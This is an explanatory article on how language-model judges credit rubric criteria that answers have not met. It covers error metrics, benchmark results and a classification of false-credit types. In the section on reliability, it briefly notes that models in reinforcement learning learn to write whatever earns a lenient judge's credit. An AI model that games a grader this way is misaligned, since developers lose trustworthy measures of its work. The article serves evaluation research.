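# When language-model judges credit rubric items that an answer has not met

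## What does it mean for a judge to mark a rubric item too leniently?

A rubric is a list of separate requirements for marking an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in AI research, traces the idea to educational measurement. Examiners wrote down what they were looking for so that other examiners could apply the same standard. AI developers now use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for much of this marking. A model in this role is called a judge, or sometimes a verifier, grader or autorater. A judge marks an item too leniently when it credits a requirement that the answer only mentions, hedges, implies or partly meets.

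Marking starts with a task, such as a customer's question, and an answer to it, usually from another model. An expert or a model has already written the criteria for that task and given each one a weight. The judge reads the task, the answer and a criterion, then returns a verdict of met or not met. In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe as common, the judge takes each criterion in a separate call and writes a short critique before its verdict. A program then turns the verdicts into a total:

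$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge marked it met and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used 7 to 20 criteria per question and gave an "Essential" one a weight of 1.0, an "Important" one 0.7 and an "Optional" one 0.3. With one criterion of each sort, an answer that meets only the last two scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 50%. If the judge wrongly credits the essential one as well, the score is 100%. (Some rubrics also list faults, such as being too wordy, with negative weights. A false "met" on one of those costs the answer points.)

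InFoBench (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of rubric grading for language models. It tests instruction-following by splitting 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. In 2025 HealthBench applied physicians' rubrics to 5,000 medical conversations, and Gunjal and colleagues used rubric verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the answers that score well on practice tasks. Developers also use verdicts to choose training data. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), for example, describes ranking responses by checklist to prepare examples of better and worse answers. A wrong verdict on one item can therefore affect a published benchmark score, a filtered dataset or a model's training.

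### One criterion and five answers

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support chatbot, "Can I return something I bought from you?" One criterion in the shop's rubric is "States that unopened items can be returned within 30 days for a full refund." This is a compound criterion, meaning that it has several elements and an answer must include all of them to meet it. Here the elements are the condition (unopened), the time limit (30 days) and the remedy (a full refund).

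| Answer | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We do have a return policy. You can read it on our website." | Not met | Right topic, but none of the three elements |
| "You can probably get all your money back on an unopened item, if you act within about a month." | Not met | Touches all three elements but commits to neither the refund nor the 30 days |
| "You have 30 days." | Not met | One element of three |
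| "You can return unopened items within 60 days for a full refund." | Not met | The time limit is wrong |
| "Yes. If the box is still sealed, send it back within 30 days and we'll refund everything you paid." | Met | All three elements, in other words |

These verdicts follow rules that researchers have given to human markers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labelled verdicts for testing judges. Under its guideline, an answer fails if it discusses a related topic but omits a required condition, figure or conclusion, so the first and third answers fail. An approximate figure does not meet an exact requirement unless the criterion allows approximation. A clear paraphrase passes, so the last answer needs neither the word "unopened" nor the phrase "full refund".

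The hedged answer is the hardest of the five to judge, but it fails. "About a month" breaks the rule on approximate figures, and "probably" doesn't satisfy a criterion that begins with "States", because the customer still doesn't know whether the shop will pay. A generous reader might credit the answer anyway, thinking the customer has learned roughly what they needed to know. If the criterion began with "Mentions the possibility of" and gave no exact number of days, the same sentence could reasonably pass.

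The 60-day answer differs from a correct one by a single figure, but it could do the most damage, because a customer who trusts it and sends the box back on day 45 gets nothing. A judge that checks for familiar words will find nearly all of them in it. The prompts printed in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) warn against this by telling the judge to go by meaning and evidence, not by the presence of keywords.

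A strict judge holds the answer to the criterion as written, which may not require everything the criterion names. The judge prompt used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows a "true" only if the answer meets every part of a criterion, but it makes an exception for examples. If a criterion calls for ways to save electricity "such as" three listed measures, one of the three is enough. None of the three elements in the refund criterion is an example, so the answer must meet all of them.

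A judge can also be too strict. It might reject the sealed-box answer because the word "unopened" is missing, or because the answer does not mention keeping the receipt, which the criterion never required. A remedy for leniency can easily increase this over-strictness.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels come from people in some studies and from a panel of stronger models in others. "Truly met" is shorthand for "met according to the reference label", and reference labels are imperfect. Two groups of people independently labelled all of RuVerBench and agreed on 90.4% of the items, and Peng and colleagues then settled the rest.

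A false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met when its reference label is "unmet", as when a judge credits the 60-day answer. A false negative is the reverse, as when a judge denies credit to the sealed-box answer. Suppose two judges mark the same 200 criteria, of which 160 are truly met and 40 are truly unmet.

| Outcome | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly met, marked met (true positives) | 156 | 132 |
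| Truly met, marked not met (false negatives) | 4 | 28 |
| Truly unmet, marked met (false positives) | 30 | 6 |
| Truly unmet, marked not met (true negatives) | 10 | 34 |

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference. Both judges get 166 out of 200 right, an accuracy of 83%. But Judge A gives credit to three in four unmet criteria. This has little effect on its accuracy because unmet criteria make up only a fifth of the total. A judge that ignored the answers and marked everything met would still reach 80%.

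Separate rates for the two groups bring the difference out:

- The **true positive rate** is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met. It is 156/160, or 97.5%, for Judge A and 132/160, or 82.5%, for Judge B.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge marks as met. It is 30/40, or 75%, for Judge A and 6/40, or 15%, for Judge B.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Judge A gets (97.5 + 25)/2, about 61%, and Judge B gets (82.5 + 85)/2, about 84%. Marking everything met gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

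Papers also use the medical terms sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate and is also called the true negative rate.

Real test sets can be just as lopsided. The coding part of RuVerBench has 698 met and 145 unmet criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 82.8% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on students' programs, not of rubric items. Most of them recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which made up only about 7.5% of the total. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% it would score by approving everything.

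The judge with higher accuracy can also be the wrong one to choose. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 cases, of which 8.3% were safety violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%. The second still had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless cases. The first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. They favor balanced accuracy mainly because it stays the same when the mix of cases changes, provided the judge's behavior on violations and on harmless cases doesn't change.

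Macro F1 is the other summary score often used in this research. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report it beside balanced accuracy in *RUBRICEVAL*, a benchmark for judges of instruction-following. For each verdict class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases that the judge finds), so it stays low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 of "met" with the F1 of "not met". This gives the rare class as much weight as the common one, so the score also reflects leniency. Judge A scores about 0.64 and Judge B about 0.78. Collot and colleagues object that precision depends on how many criteria are truly met, so macro F1 can change from one test set to another even when the judge hasn't changed.

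The denominator is worth checking in any published "false positive" figure. Mahmoud and colleagues give false positives as a share of all verdicts, so their percentages for agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100. By that count, Judge A's figure is 15% (30 of 200). Its false positive rate, which is the chance that it marks an unmet criterion as met, is 75% (30 of 40).

None of these measures quite separates a lenient judge from a merely careless one. *Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model that does. The judge applies the criterion properly with some probability $P_c$. The rest of the time it guesses, and $P_+$ is the probability that the guess is favourable. This gives

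$$\text{true positive rate} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = (1-P_c)P_+$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $P_c$. For Judge A that is 97.5% minus 75%, or 22.5%, which makes $P_+$ about 97%. Judge A rarely applies the criterion and otherwise nearly always guesses "met". Judge B applies it 67.5% of the time and guesses "met" in about 46% of the remaining cases, so its mistakes don't lean strongly towards credit. Real judges don't guess at random, and their errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer, but the model still shows that leniency depends on the direction of a judge's errors as well as their number.

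### Generous grades and faulty rubrics

Leniency on a rubric item is easier to show than generosity in an overall grade. Before rubrics spread, a judge would often give the whole answer a single mark, and Gunjal and colleagues used a grade from 1 to 10 as one of their comparisons. One judge might give a warm, well-organised reply to the shop's customer an 8 even though it gets the time limit wrong. Another might give it a 6, and it would be hard to prove either mistaken. The verdict on the refund criterion is easier to check because the answer either gives the 30 days or it doesn't.

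The two can still affect each other. Human raters are prone to halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite this and related effects in language models as a reason to judge criteria separately. The prompts in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* likewise tell the judge to look at one criterion and ignore the overall quality of the answer.

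A judge can give about the right amount of credit overall and still get individual verdicts wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch report the offset, the gap between the share of criteria a judge marks as met and the share that are truly met, separately from accuracy. Judge A marks 93% as met when the true share is 80%, an offset of +13 points. Judge B's offset is −11 points, yet it still marks six unmet criteria as met. A judge with ten false positives and ten false negatives would have an offset of zero.

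The fault may also lie in the rubric. Suppose the shop never refunds clearance items, but the rubric omits this. An answer that promises the standard refund and leaves out the exception meets the criterion, so a judge is correct to credit it, even though it misleads a customer with a clearance kettle. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate judge error from rubric faults. To find judge error, they give the same answers and rubric to a stronger panel of models and look for credits that the panel rejects. To find rubric faults, they compare strong judges that use the rubric with strong judges that assess the answers without it. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check whether its content is true or penalise content that should not be there. Even a judge with no false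 positives would therefore give most of its credit for what an answer includes, and would have few chances to mark it down for being wrong.

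## What kinds of incomplete answer get credited, and why?

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met but three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all marked it as not met. They sorted these cases of false credit into three types. In 36.0% of them, the answer satisfied only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29.4%, the answer addressed the right subject but lacked the specific claim that the criterion required.

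### Six kinds of false credit

Each group has two sub-types. The table applies all six to the online shop and its criterion, "States that unopened items can be returned within 30 days for a full refund." Two rows use a different criterion, because the shop's criterion contains no list and doesn't ask for a reason.

| Sub-type | Share of cases | What the judge does | An answer it might wrongly credit |
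|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct (partial compound) | 32.9% | Accepts one required element and skips another | "You can return unopened items for a full refund." (No time limit) |
| Incomplete list (partial compound) | 3.1% | Accepts fewer items than the criterion requires | "You can post it back or bring it to a shop," when the criterion requires three ways to return an item |
| Inferred content (implicit as explicit) | 17.9% | Supplies a claim that the answer never makes | "Leave the box sealed, send it back within 30 days and we'll sort it out." (No mention of a refund) |
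| Missing supporting element (implicit as explicit) | 16.6% | Accepts the main claim without its required reason, contrast or qualifier | "You can't return earphones once you've opened them," when the criterion also requires the reason |
| Related concept accepted (imprecise matching) | 8.3% | Takes a neighbouring idea for the required one | "You can return unopened items within 30 days for store credit." |
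| Broad topic match (imprecise matching) | 21.1% | Checks the subject and not the claim | "We do have a return policy. You can read it on our website." |

The answer that promised a refund within 60 days would also count as a broad topic match, because the definition covers judges that don't check exact facts.

Models did most of the sorting. GPT-5.4 read each criterion, the judge's explanation for its "met" verdict and the panel's three explanations for "not met", then wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed. Its instructions barred any mention of the topic, so each sentence describes only the structure of the mistake. Clustering these sentences produced the six sub-types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each sentence to a sub-type or to "other". In a sample sentence for a missing conjunct, the judge "accepted partial satisfaction of a multi-part requirement as full credit".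 For a missing supporting element, it "verified the presence of a recommendation but not the accompanying explanation". For a broad topic match, it "matched on surface topic relevance instead of verifying the specific claim".

These sub-types overlap, so differences of a point or two between them mean little. The sample sentence for a missing conjunct also criticizes the judge for ignoring a required distinction between two categories. That would also fit a missing supporting element, whose definition includes a missing contrast. A reply to the shop's customer that leaves out "unopened" lacks both an element and a qualifier.

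The very small share for incomplete lists is harder to dismiss, because criteria that ask for several items carried 17.9% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics, so judges had plenty of chances to accept a short list. Judges may count items fairly well, or the sorting model may have put many short lists under "missing conjunct".

### How reliable are the shares?

GPT-5.4 worked from the explanations without seeing the answer. It was also a member of the panel, so it was partly explaining why its own verdict was right. Its instructions presupposed that the judge had made a mistake.

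Some of the credits were probably fair. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on roughly 3,000 verdicts in each field, using different answers and rubrics. The panel's unanimous refusals scored a macro F1 of about 0.80 against the experts' verdicts. That is within the range of agreement between human experts on similar rubrics, but an expert could still overturn many of the refusals. This is most likely with inferred content, where careful readers can disagree about whether an answer has implied something clearly enough.

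Ordinary answers might also fail in different proportions, because these answers came from models in reinforcement learning, which learn to write whatever earns credit from the judge. The researchers asked the models the same 300 questions in each field every 25 training steps, so several cases can come from one criterion. But the mix of failures barely changed during training, and it was much the same in medicine and in science.

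The mix of false credits was also nearly the same for two judges of very different quality. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker one, gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different kinds occurred in similar proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in rubric checking rather than the blind spots of a particular model. Two judges are weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI built both. Both also used the same rubrics, which partly determine the mix, because a judge can accept an incomplete list only if a criterion asks for a list. The result does support the narrower claim that the better judge made far fewer of these mistakes but still made the same kinds.

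These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how likely each kind of error is. Missing conjuncts make up 32.9% of the false credits, but the chance that a judge wrongly credits a half-met compound criterion also depends on how many such criteria it graded.

### Cases from research reports and coding agents

The same kind of mistake occurs in answers that no one trained against the judge. Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts that leading models gave on RuVerBench and compared the models' justifications with the human labellers' reasons. They describe two main patterns. In "partial satisfaction", the judge accepts a fragment of evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In "requirement expansion", the judge requires something that the criterion doesn't.

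One criterion required a table row about a study by Domian and colleagues to include the study's title, an F-test (a statistical test) and industry diversification. The row gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met because of what the row contained, even though required fields were missing. A person skimming the table could easily make the same mistake, because the row covers the right study and looks full.

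Two other cases involve criteria that apply to everything in the output. One required all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview credited it because the report as a whole had that time frame, but missed older evidence in the text. Another asked a coding agent to parameterise similar tests, which means writing one test that runs on many inputs instead of many near-copies. GPT-5.4 gave credit because some tests were parameterised, even though repetitive ones remained. The classification by Mahmoud and colleagues has no separate name for this mistake of treating partial compliance as full compliance.

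Sometimes the judge applies a more sensible rule in place of the criterion. One criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it, but the agent edited, without first reading it, a file it had just created. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview credited this on the grounds that the agent already knew what was in the file. Another criterion required all user-facing text to be in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro credited English output because the user had written in English. Both reasons are reasonable views of what a good agent should do, but the criteria made no such exceptions.

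Peng and colleagues also give a condensed example, based on a real case, in which an assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge said it had, because the assistant had kept the key secret, which is a clear case of accepting a related concept.

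Requirement expansion is the opposite error, in which a judge refuses credit for a criterion that the answer has met because it adds a requirement of its own. For example, one report met a criterion by describing GitHub's filters for catching matches with public code. Claude Opus 4.7 refused credit because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

RuVerBench excludes criteria that combine several independent conditions, but an answer can still partly satisfy one of the remaining criteria. A single requirement can have many parts to check, such as the fields of a row or the dates in a report.

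### Hedged answers

Nothing in the classification quite fits the hedged reply to the shop's customer, with its "probably" and its "about a month".

The closest evidence comes from tests of whole answers, and it mostly suggests that judges penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark, whose question-answering part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in a plain version, a confident version ("I am confident that...") and a hedged version ("I'm not sure, but..."). GPT-4o inserted the phrases and people checked the results. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was correct. The table gives the share of answers that each judge accepted, for 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers that GPT-4 originally wrote.

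| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often than unhedged ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. GPT-4-turbo accepted both right and wrong answers slightly more often when they were hedged. On answers from a second system, its acceptance of correct answers was 0.7 points lower with hedging and its acceptance of incorrect ones was 1.3 points higher, so its tendency to favor hedged answers was weak at most.

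The penalty for hedging can be much larger when a judge compares two answers. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when the stronger model's answers contained hedges. Hedging hardly affected nine human markers, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

EMBER treats any reaction to a hedge as a mistake, because "I'm not sure, but" doesn't change which answer the text gives. But when a rubric item begins with "States that", a judge may well be right to mark down "probably". EMBER's hedges also add a doubtful phrase to an otherwise exact answer, while "about a month" makes the figure itself imprecise. A judge could mark down the doubtful phrase and still accept the imprecise figure. EMBER's five judges are also all at least two years old.

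In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of models that answer questions, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a judge with nothing else to go on would have some reason to distrust a hedge. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and the judges in EMBER's question-answering test had a reference answer to check against, so they didn't need to rely on hedging.

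Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on rubric items, by adding "probably" to a required element and comparing the verdicts, so it is unknown whether judges are too generous to hedged answers on single criteria. The results on whole answers give more reason to expect them to be too strict.

### Why judges give the credit

The classifications describe what the judge overlooked. They don't establish why, and the evidence on causes is much thinner.

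Mahmoud and colleagues gave every judge a prompt that requires an answer to meet all parts of a criterion, so a missing instruction can't explain why judges credited answers that met only some parts. The prompt had no such rule about implied statements, so when a judge credited content that an answer only implied, the judge and the panel may have been using different standards. Some prompts encourage lenient grading. Under the default prompt for research reports in RuVerBench, the judge should accept an answer that "adequately expresses the main content" of a criterion, but should also reject partial coverage.

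Judges have been observed to credit claims that an answer never makes. One proposed cause, still conjecture, is that they fill gaps from context. A judge reads the criterion along with the answer, so it already knows what the missing claim would be. If the criterion requires the answer to offer a full refund, the judge may read "we'll sort it out" as offering one. This habit is useful in ordinary conversation, where people leave a lot unsaid and expect others to understand. The evidence that judges fill gaps this way comes largely from the explanations they write, which may be justifications produced to fit their verdicts.

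The evidence for topic matching is also indirect. Judges accepted material on the right subject in the Domian row and in 21.1% of the cases in the classification, but that doesn't prove that familiar words caused the verdicts. EMBER's experiment shows that wording can change a verdict when the content stays the same, though the extra words usually lowered acceptance. A direct test would change one fact in a good answer, such as 30 days to 60, and keep nearly all the words.

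Unclear instructions may also lead judges to credit unmet items. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier-like judge that returns probabilities and writes no text, on criteria for students' chemistry answers. One criterion was the bare statement "any additional energy becomes kinetic energy", with a label for the sentence it belonged to. When Jev received only the criteria, it credited 61.1% of the unmet ones. Adding an instruction to decide whether the answer satisfied the criterion, with definitions of "met" and "unmet", cut this to 34.9% and left the false negative rate near 10%. Perhaps Jev had partly been judging whether the statement was true rather than whether the student had written it. The same addition made almost no difference on medical criteria from HealthBench (30.9% before and 31.4% after), so this can be only part of the explanation.

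Peng and colleagues emphasize the length of the material as an explanation for judges' errors. The research reports in RuVerBench average 7,100 tokens (pieces of words) and the records of coding agents average 49,400, with the relevant evidence often scattered across many steps. Judges and human labellers were both less accurate on the coding records. The labellers' average balanced accuracy against the final labels was 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding. This fits the length explanation, but coding records also contain failed attempts, repairs and tool calls whose order matters, and any of these could confuse a judge.

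Scattered evidence can lead to false credit when a criterion covers the whole output and the judge overlooks a violation, as with the old evidence in the 2019–2023 report. If a criterion instead requires something to appear once, a judge that overlooks it will wrongly refuse credit. Length can't explain most of the cases that Mahmoud and colleagues collected, because their training set-up capped answers at 2,000 tokens.

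Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, and concluded that errors depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion. But the overlap is higher than chance would produce, so some items do seem to mislead different judges in the same way. Two judges that each erred independently on 8% of items would share only about 4% of their combined errors.

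Rao and Callison-Burch found stronger signs of shared error. They took the most confident mistakes that another classifier-like judge, Perplexity's Decider, made on HealthBench criteria and checked how language-model judges marked the same items. The language models repeated 44.4% of those mistakes, compared with the 24.8% expected if the errors had been independent. Their list of possible causes includes overly literal reading, marking conventions that the rubric leaves out, habits shared through training data and disagreement among the human raters. They say that their data cannot distinguish between these causes. They drew up the list mainly to explain graded scales, on which most of the judges marked lower than people did, so it explains shared errors better than it explains leniency.

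## How often does it happen, and are some judges too strict instead?

Small, cheap judges can credit half of the unmet criteria, while the best judges wrongly credit perhaps one in ten or twenty. In some tests, strong judges are more likely to wrongly refuse credit than to wrongly give it, so not all judges are lenient. Few published results separate the two kinds of error, so readers often have to calculate the rates from other figures.

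### Research reports and coding records

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench from four existing benchmarks whose criteria people had written or checked. It has 1,615 items on research reports and 843 on the records of coding agents. Each of 18 models received the task, the output and one criterion, and returned a verdict with a short reason. Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of criterion in each domain.

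| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human labellers (average of two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge of research reports matches the human average, and GPT-5.4 comes within about a point of that average on coding. The comparison slightly favors the humans because Peng and colleagues rechecked only the items on which the two human groups disagreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it remains in the final label, and a judge that got the item right is scored as wrong.

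Balanced accuracy doesn't show which way a judge errs, but it does limit how lenient the judge can be. The error rate on met criteria and the error rate on unmet criteria add up to twice the shortfall from 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview falls 5.3 points short on research reports, so its false positive rate there can't be above 10.6%, and it would be 5.3% if the two rates were equal. By the same sum, GPT-5.4's false positive rate on coding records is at most 21.2%. For Qwen3.5-27B the limit is 52%, which is too loose to be of much use. (All of these are averages over the four types of criterion.)

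Small differences between judges in the coding column mean little, because a few verdicts can change a judge's rank. Only 145 of the coding criteria are unmet, and they are spread over four types. When Peng and colleagues ran six of the judges repeatedly, the standard deviations of the coding scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.08 points.

Across the judges, criteria about logic and facts were also harder to judge than those about format and numbers. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format criteria but 86.4 on logic criteria, which cover chains of reasoning, causes and implicit conditions.

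RuVerBench is probably easier for judges than many rubrics used in practice, because it leaves out criteria with several independent conditions, the most common source of false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' classification. On the other hand, the results for the leading closed models date from April and May 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 with stronger models, which may well score higher.

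### Criteria that judges dispute

Pan and colleagues' RUBRICEVAL (March 2026) concentrates on difficult cases. It has 3,486 items about whether an answer followed an instruction. Four judge models first marked each whole rubric at once, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became the reference label and the item joined the easy part (2,034 items). If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each read the judges' reasons and gave a ruling. Items on which these two agreed became the hard part (1,452 items), and Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

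GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part. Three other judges were tested on both parts, and all scored lower on the hard part: Qwen3-235B fell from 89.9% to 63.9%, o3-mini from 87.2% to 70.2%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 89.6% to 75.9%. Newer models did not always do better on the hard part. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 55.7%.

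These figures don't measure how often a judge errs on an ordinary rubric. When four judges split over a yes-or-no question, at most three can be right, so selecting the hard items this way capped the judges' average accuracy on them at 75%. Even the easy part leaves out every item the four judges agreed on at first. The hard part does show that GPT-4o does little better than chance on criteria that divide capable judges.

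The labels in the hard part also limit what a judge can score. Pan and colleagues tested their method on disputed items that people had labelled, and the two arbiters' shared ruling matched the human label 85.4% of the time. A judge that always agreed with people might therefore score only about 85% on the hard part. The top score is o3's 84.8%, but o3 helped to set the labels, so that score partly measures its agreement with itself.

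### From shares of verdicts to error rates

Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives and false negatives separately. They were choosing a judge for reinforcement learning, so they tested candidate judges on answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They used the majority vote of their panel of three stronger models as the reference label.

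Their false positive figures are shares of all verdicts, so turning one into a false positive rate means dividing by the share of criteria that are truly unmet:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives as a share of all verdicts}}{\text{share of criteria truly unmet}}$$

The results for the candidate judges don't include the share of criteria that were unmet, so the last two columns of the table, which covers medicine, assume 70%. This is a reasonable guess because the same small model, before any training, earned only about 25% of the available credit in medicine and 30% in science when all three panel members had to agree.

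| Judge | Agreement with panel | False positives (share of all verdicts) | False negatives (share of all verdicts) | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 7% | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 11% | 10% |
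| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 53% | 3% |

By the estimated rates, GPT-5 is more strict than lenient, since it wrongly refuses about 10% of met criteria and wrongly credits about 6% of unmet ones. It makes more false positives than false negatives in total only because there are more unmet criteria to get wrong. All seven judges look lenient in the published shares, where each makes more false positives than false negatives. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also lenient by the estimated rates, crediting about half of the unmet criteria and refusing almost none of the met ones.

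The conclusion about GPT-5 depends on the assumption that 70% of the criteria were unmet. If only 60% were unmet, its two rates would be nearly equal, at 7.3% and 7.5%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's false positive rate would rise to 62%, so the conclusion about that judge would still hold.

A judge can also be too lenient in one subject and too strict in another. In science, GPT-4o-mini's false positives rose to 19.8% of all verdicts and its false negatives fell to 4.4%. Under the same 70% assumption, it wrongly credits about 28% of unmet science criteria and wrongly rejects about 15% of met ones. In medicine, it was more likely to reject a met criterion than to credit an unmet one.

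GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B are old models now, but their error rates still matter because training runs need a great many verdicts and still often use cheap judges. Mahmoud and colleagues give the higher cost of GPT-OSS-120B as part of the reason.

### Which way does a judge lean?

*Judging the Judges* quantifies the direction of a judge's errors with a model of leniency. In this model, the judge applies the criterion properly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, with each guess being "met" with probability $P_+$.

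$P_c$ is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). False positives come only from guesses, so the FPR is $(1-P_c)P_+$, and dividing it by $1-P_c$ leaves $P_+$:

$$P_+ = \frac{\text{FPR}}{1 - \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}}$$

A hypothetical judge that credits 95% of met criteria and 30% of unmet ones has a $P_c$ of 0.65 and a $P_+$ of about 0.86 (0.30/0.35).

Because $1-\text{TPR}$ is the false negative rate, $P_+$ is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. A value above 0.5 means that the judge leans towards giving credit. In the estimates for medicine, $P_+$ is about 0.39 for GPT-5, 0.70 for GPT-5-mini and 0.94 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

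*Judging the Judges* estimated $P_c$ and $P_+$ for 11 language models that marked short answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. Ten of the 11 had a $P_+$ above 0.5, ranging from 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.99 for Llama-2-70B. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge and had a $P_+$ of 0.19. Capable judges still leaned towards credit, but this affected fewer of their verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo's $P_c$ was 0.87, which implies a false positive rate of about 9% and a false negative rate of about 4%.

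The judges did much worse on partial answers than that average suggests. When an answer gave only part of what the question required, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI", GPT-4 Turbo rejected it 33.9% of the time and Llama-3-70B 23.3%. By comparison, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3-70B rejected 96.6%.

Some of this may come from the instructions. The human markers were explicitly told to count underspecified answers as incorrect, while the judge prompt printed in the paper only asks whether the response is correct. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and they were judging trivia answers rather than rubric items. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any overall false positive rate, because if the answers completely ignore most of the unmet criteria in a test, a judge can have a low rate and still credit most of the half-met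 ones. The result also fits poorly with the leniency model's assumption that a guess doesn't depend on the answer, so $P_+$ is best taken as a summary of which way the errors fall, not as a description of how the judge works.

### Judges that are stricter than people

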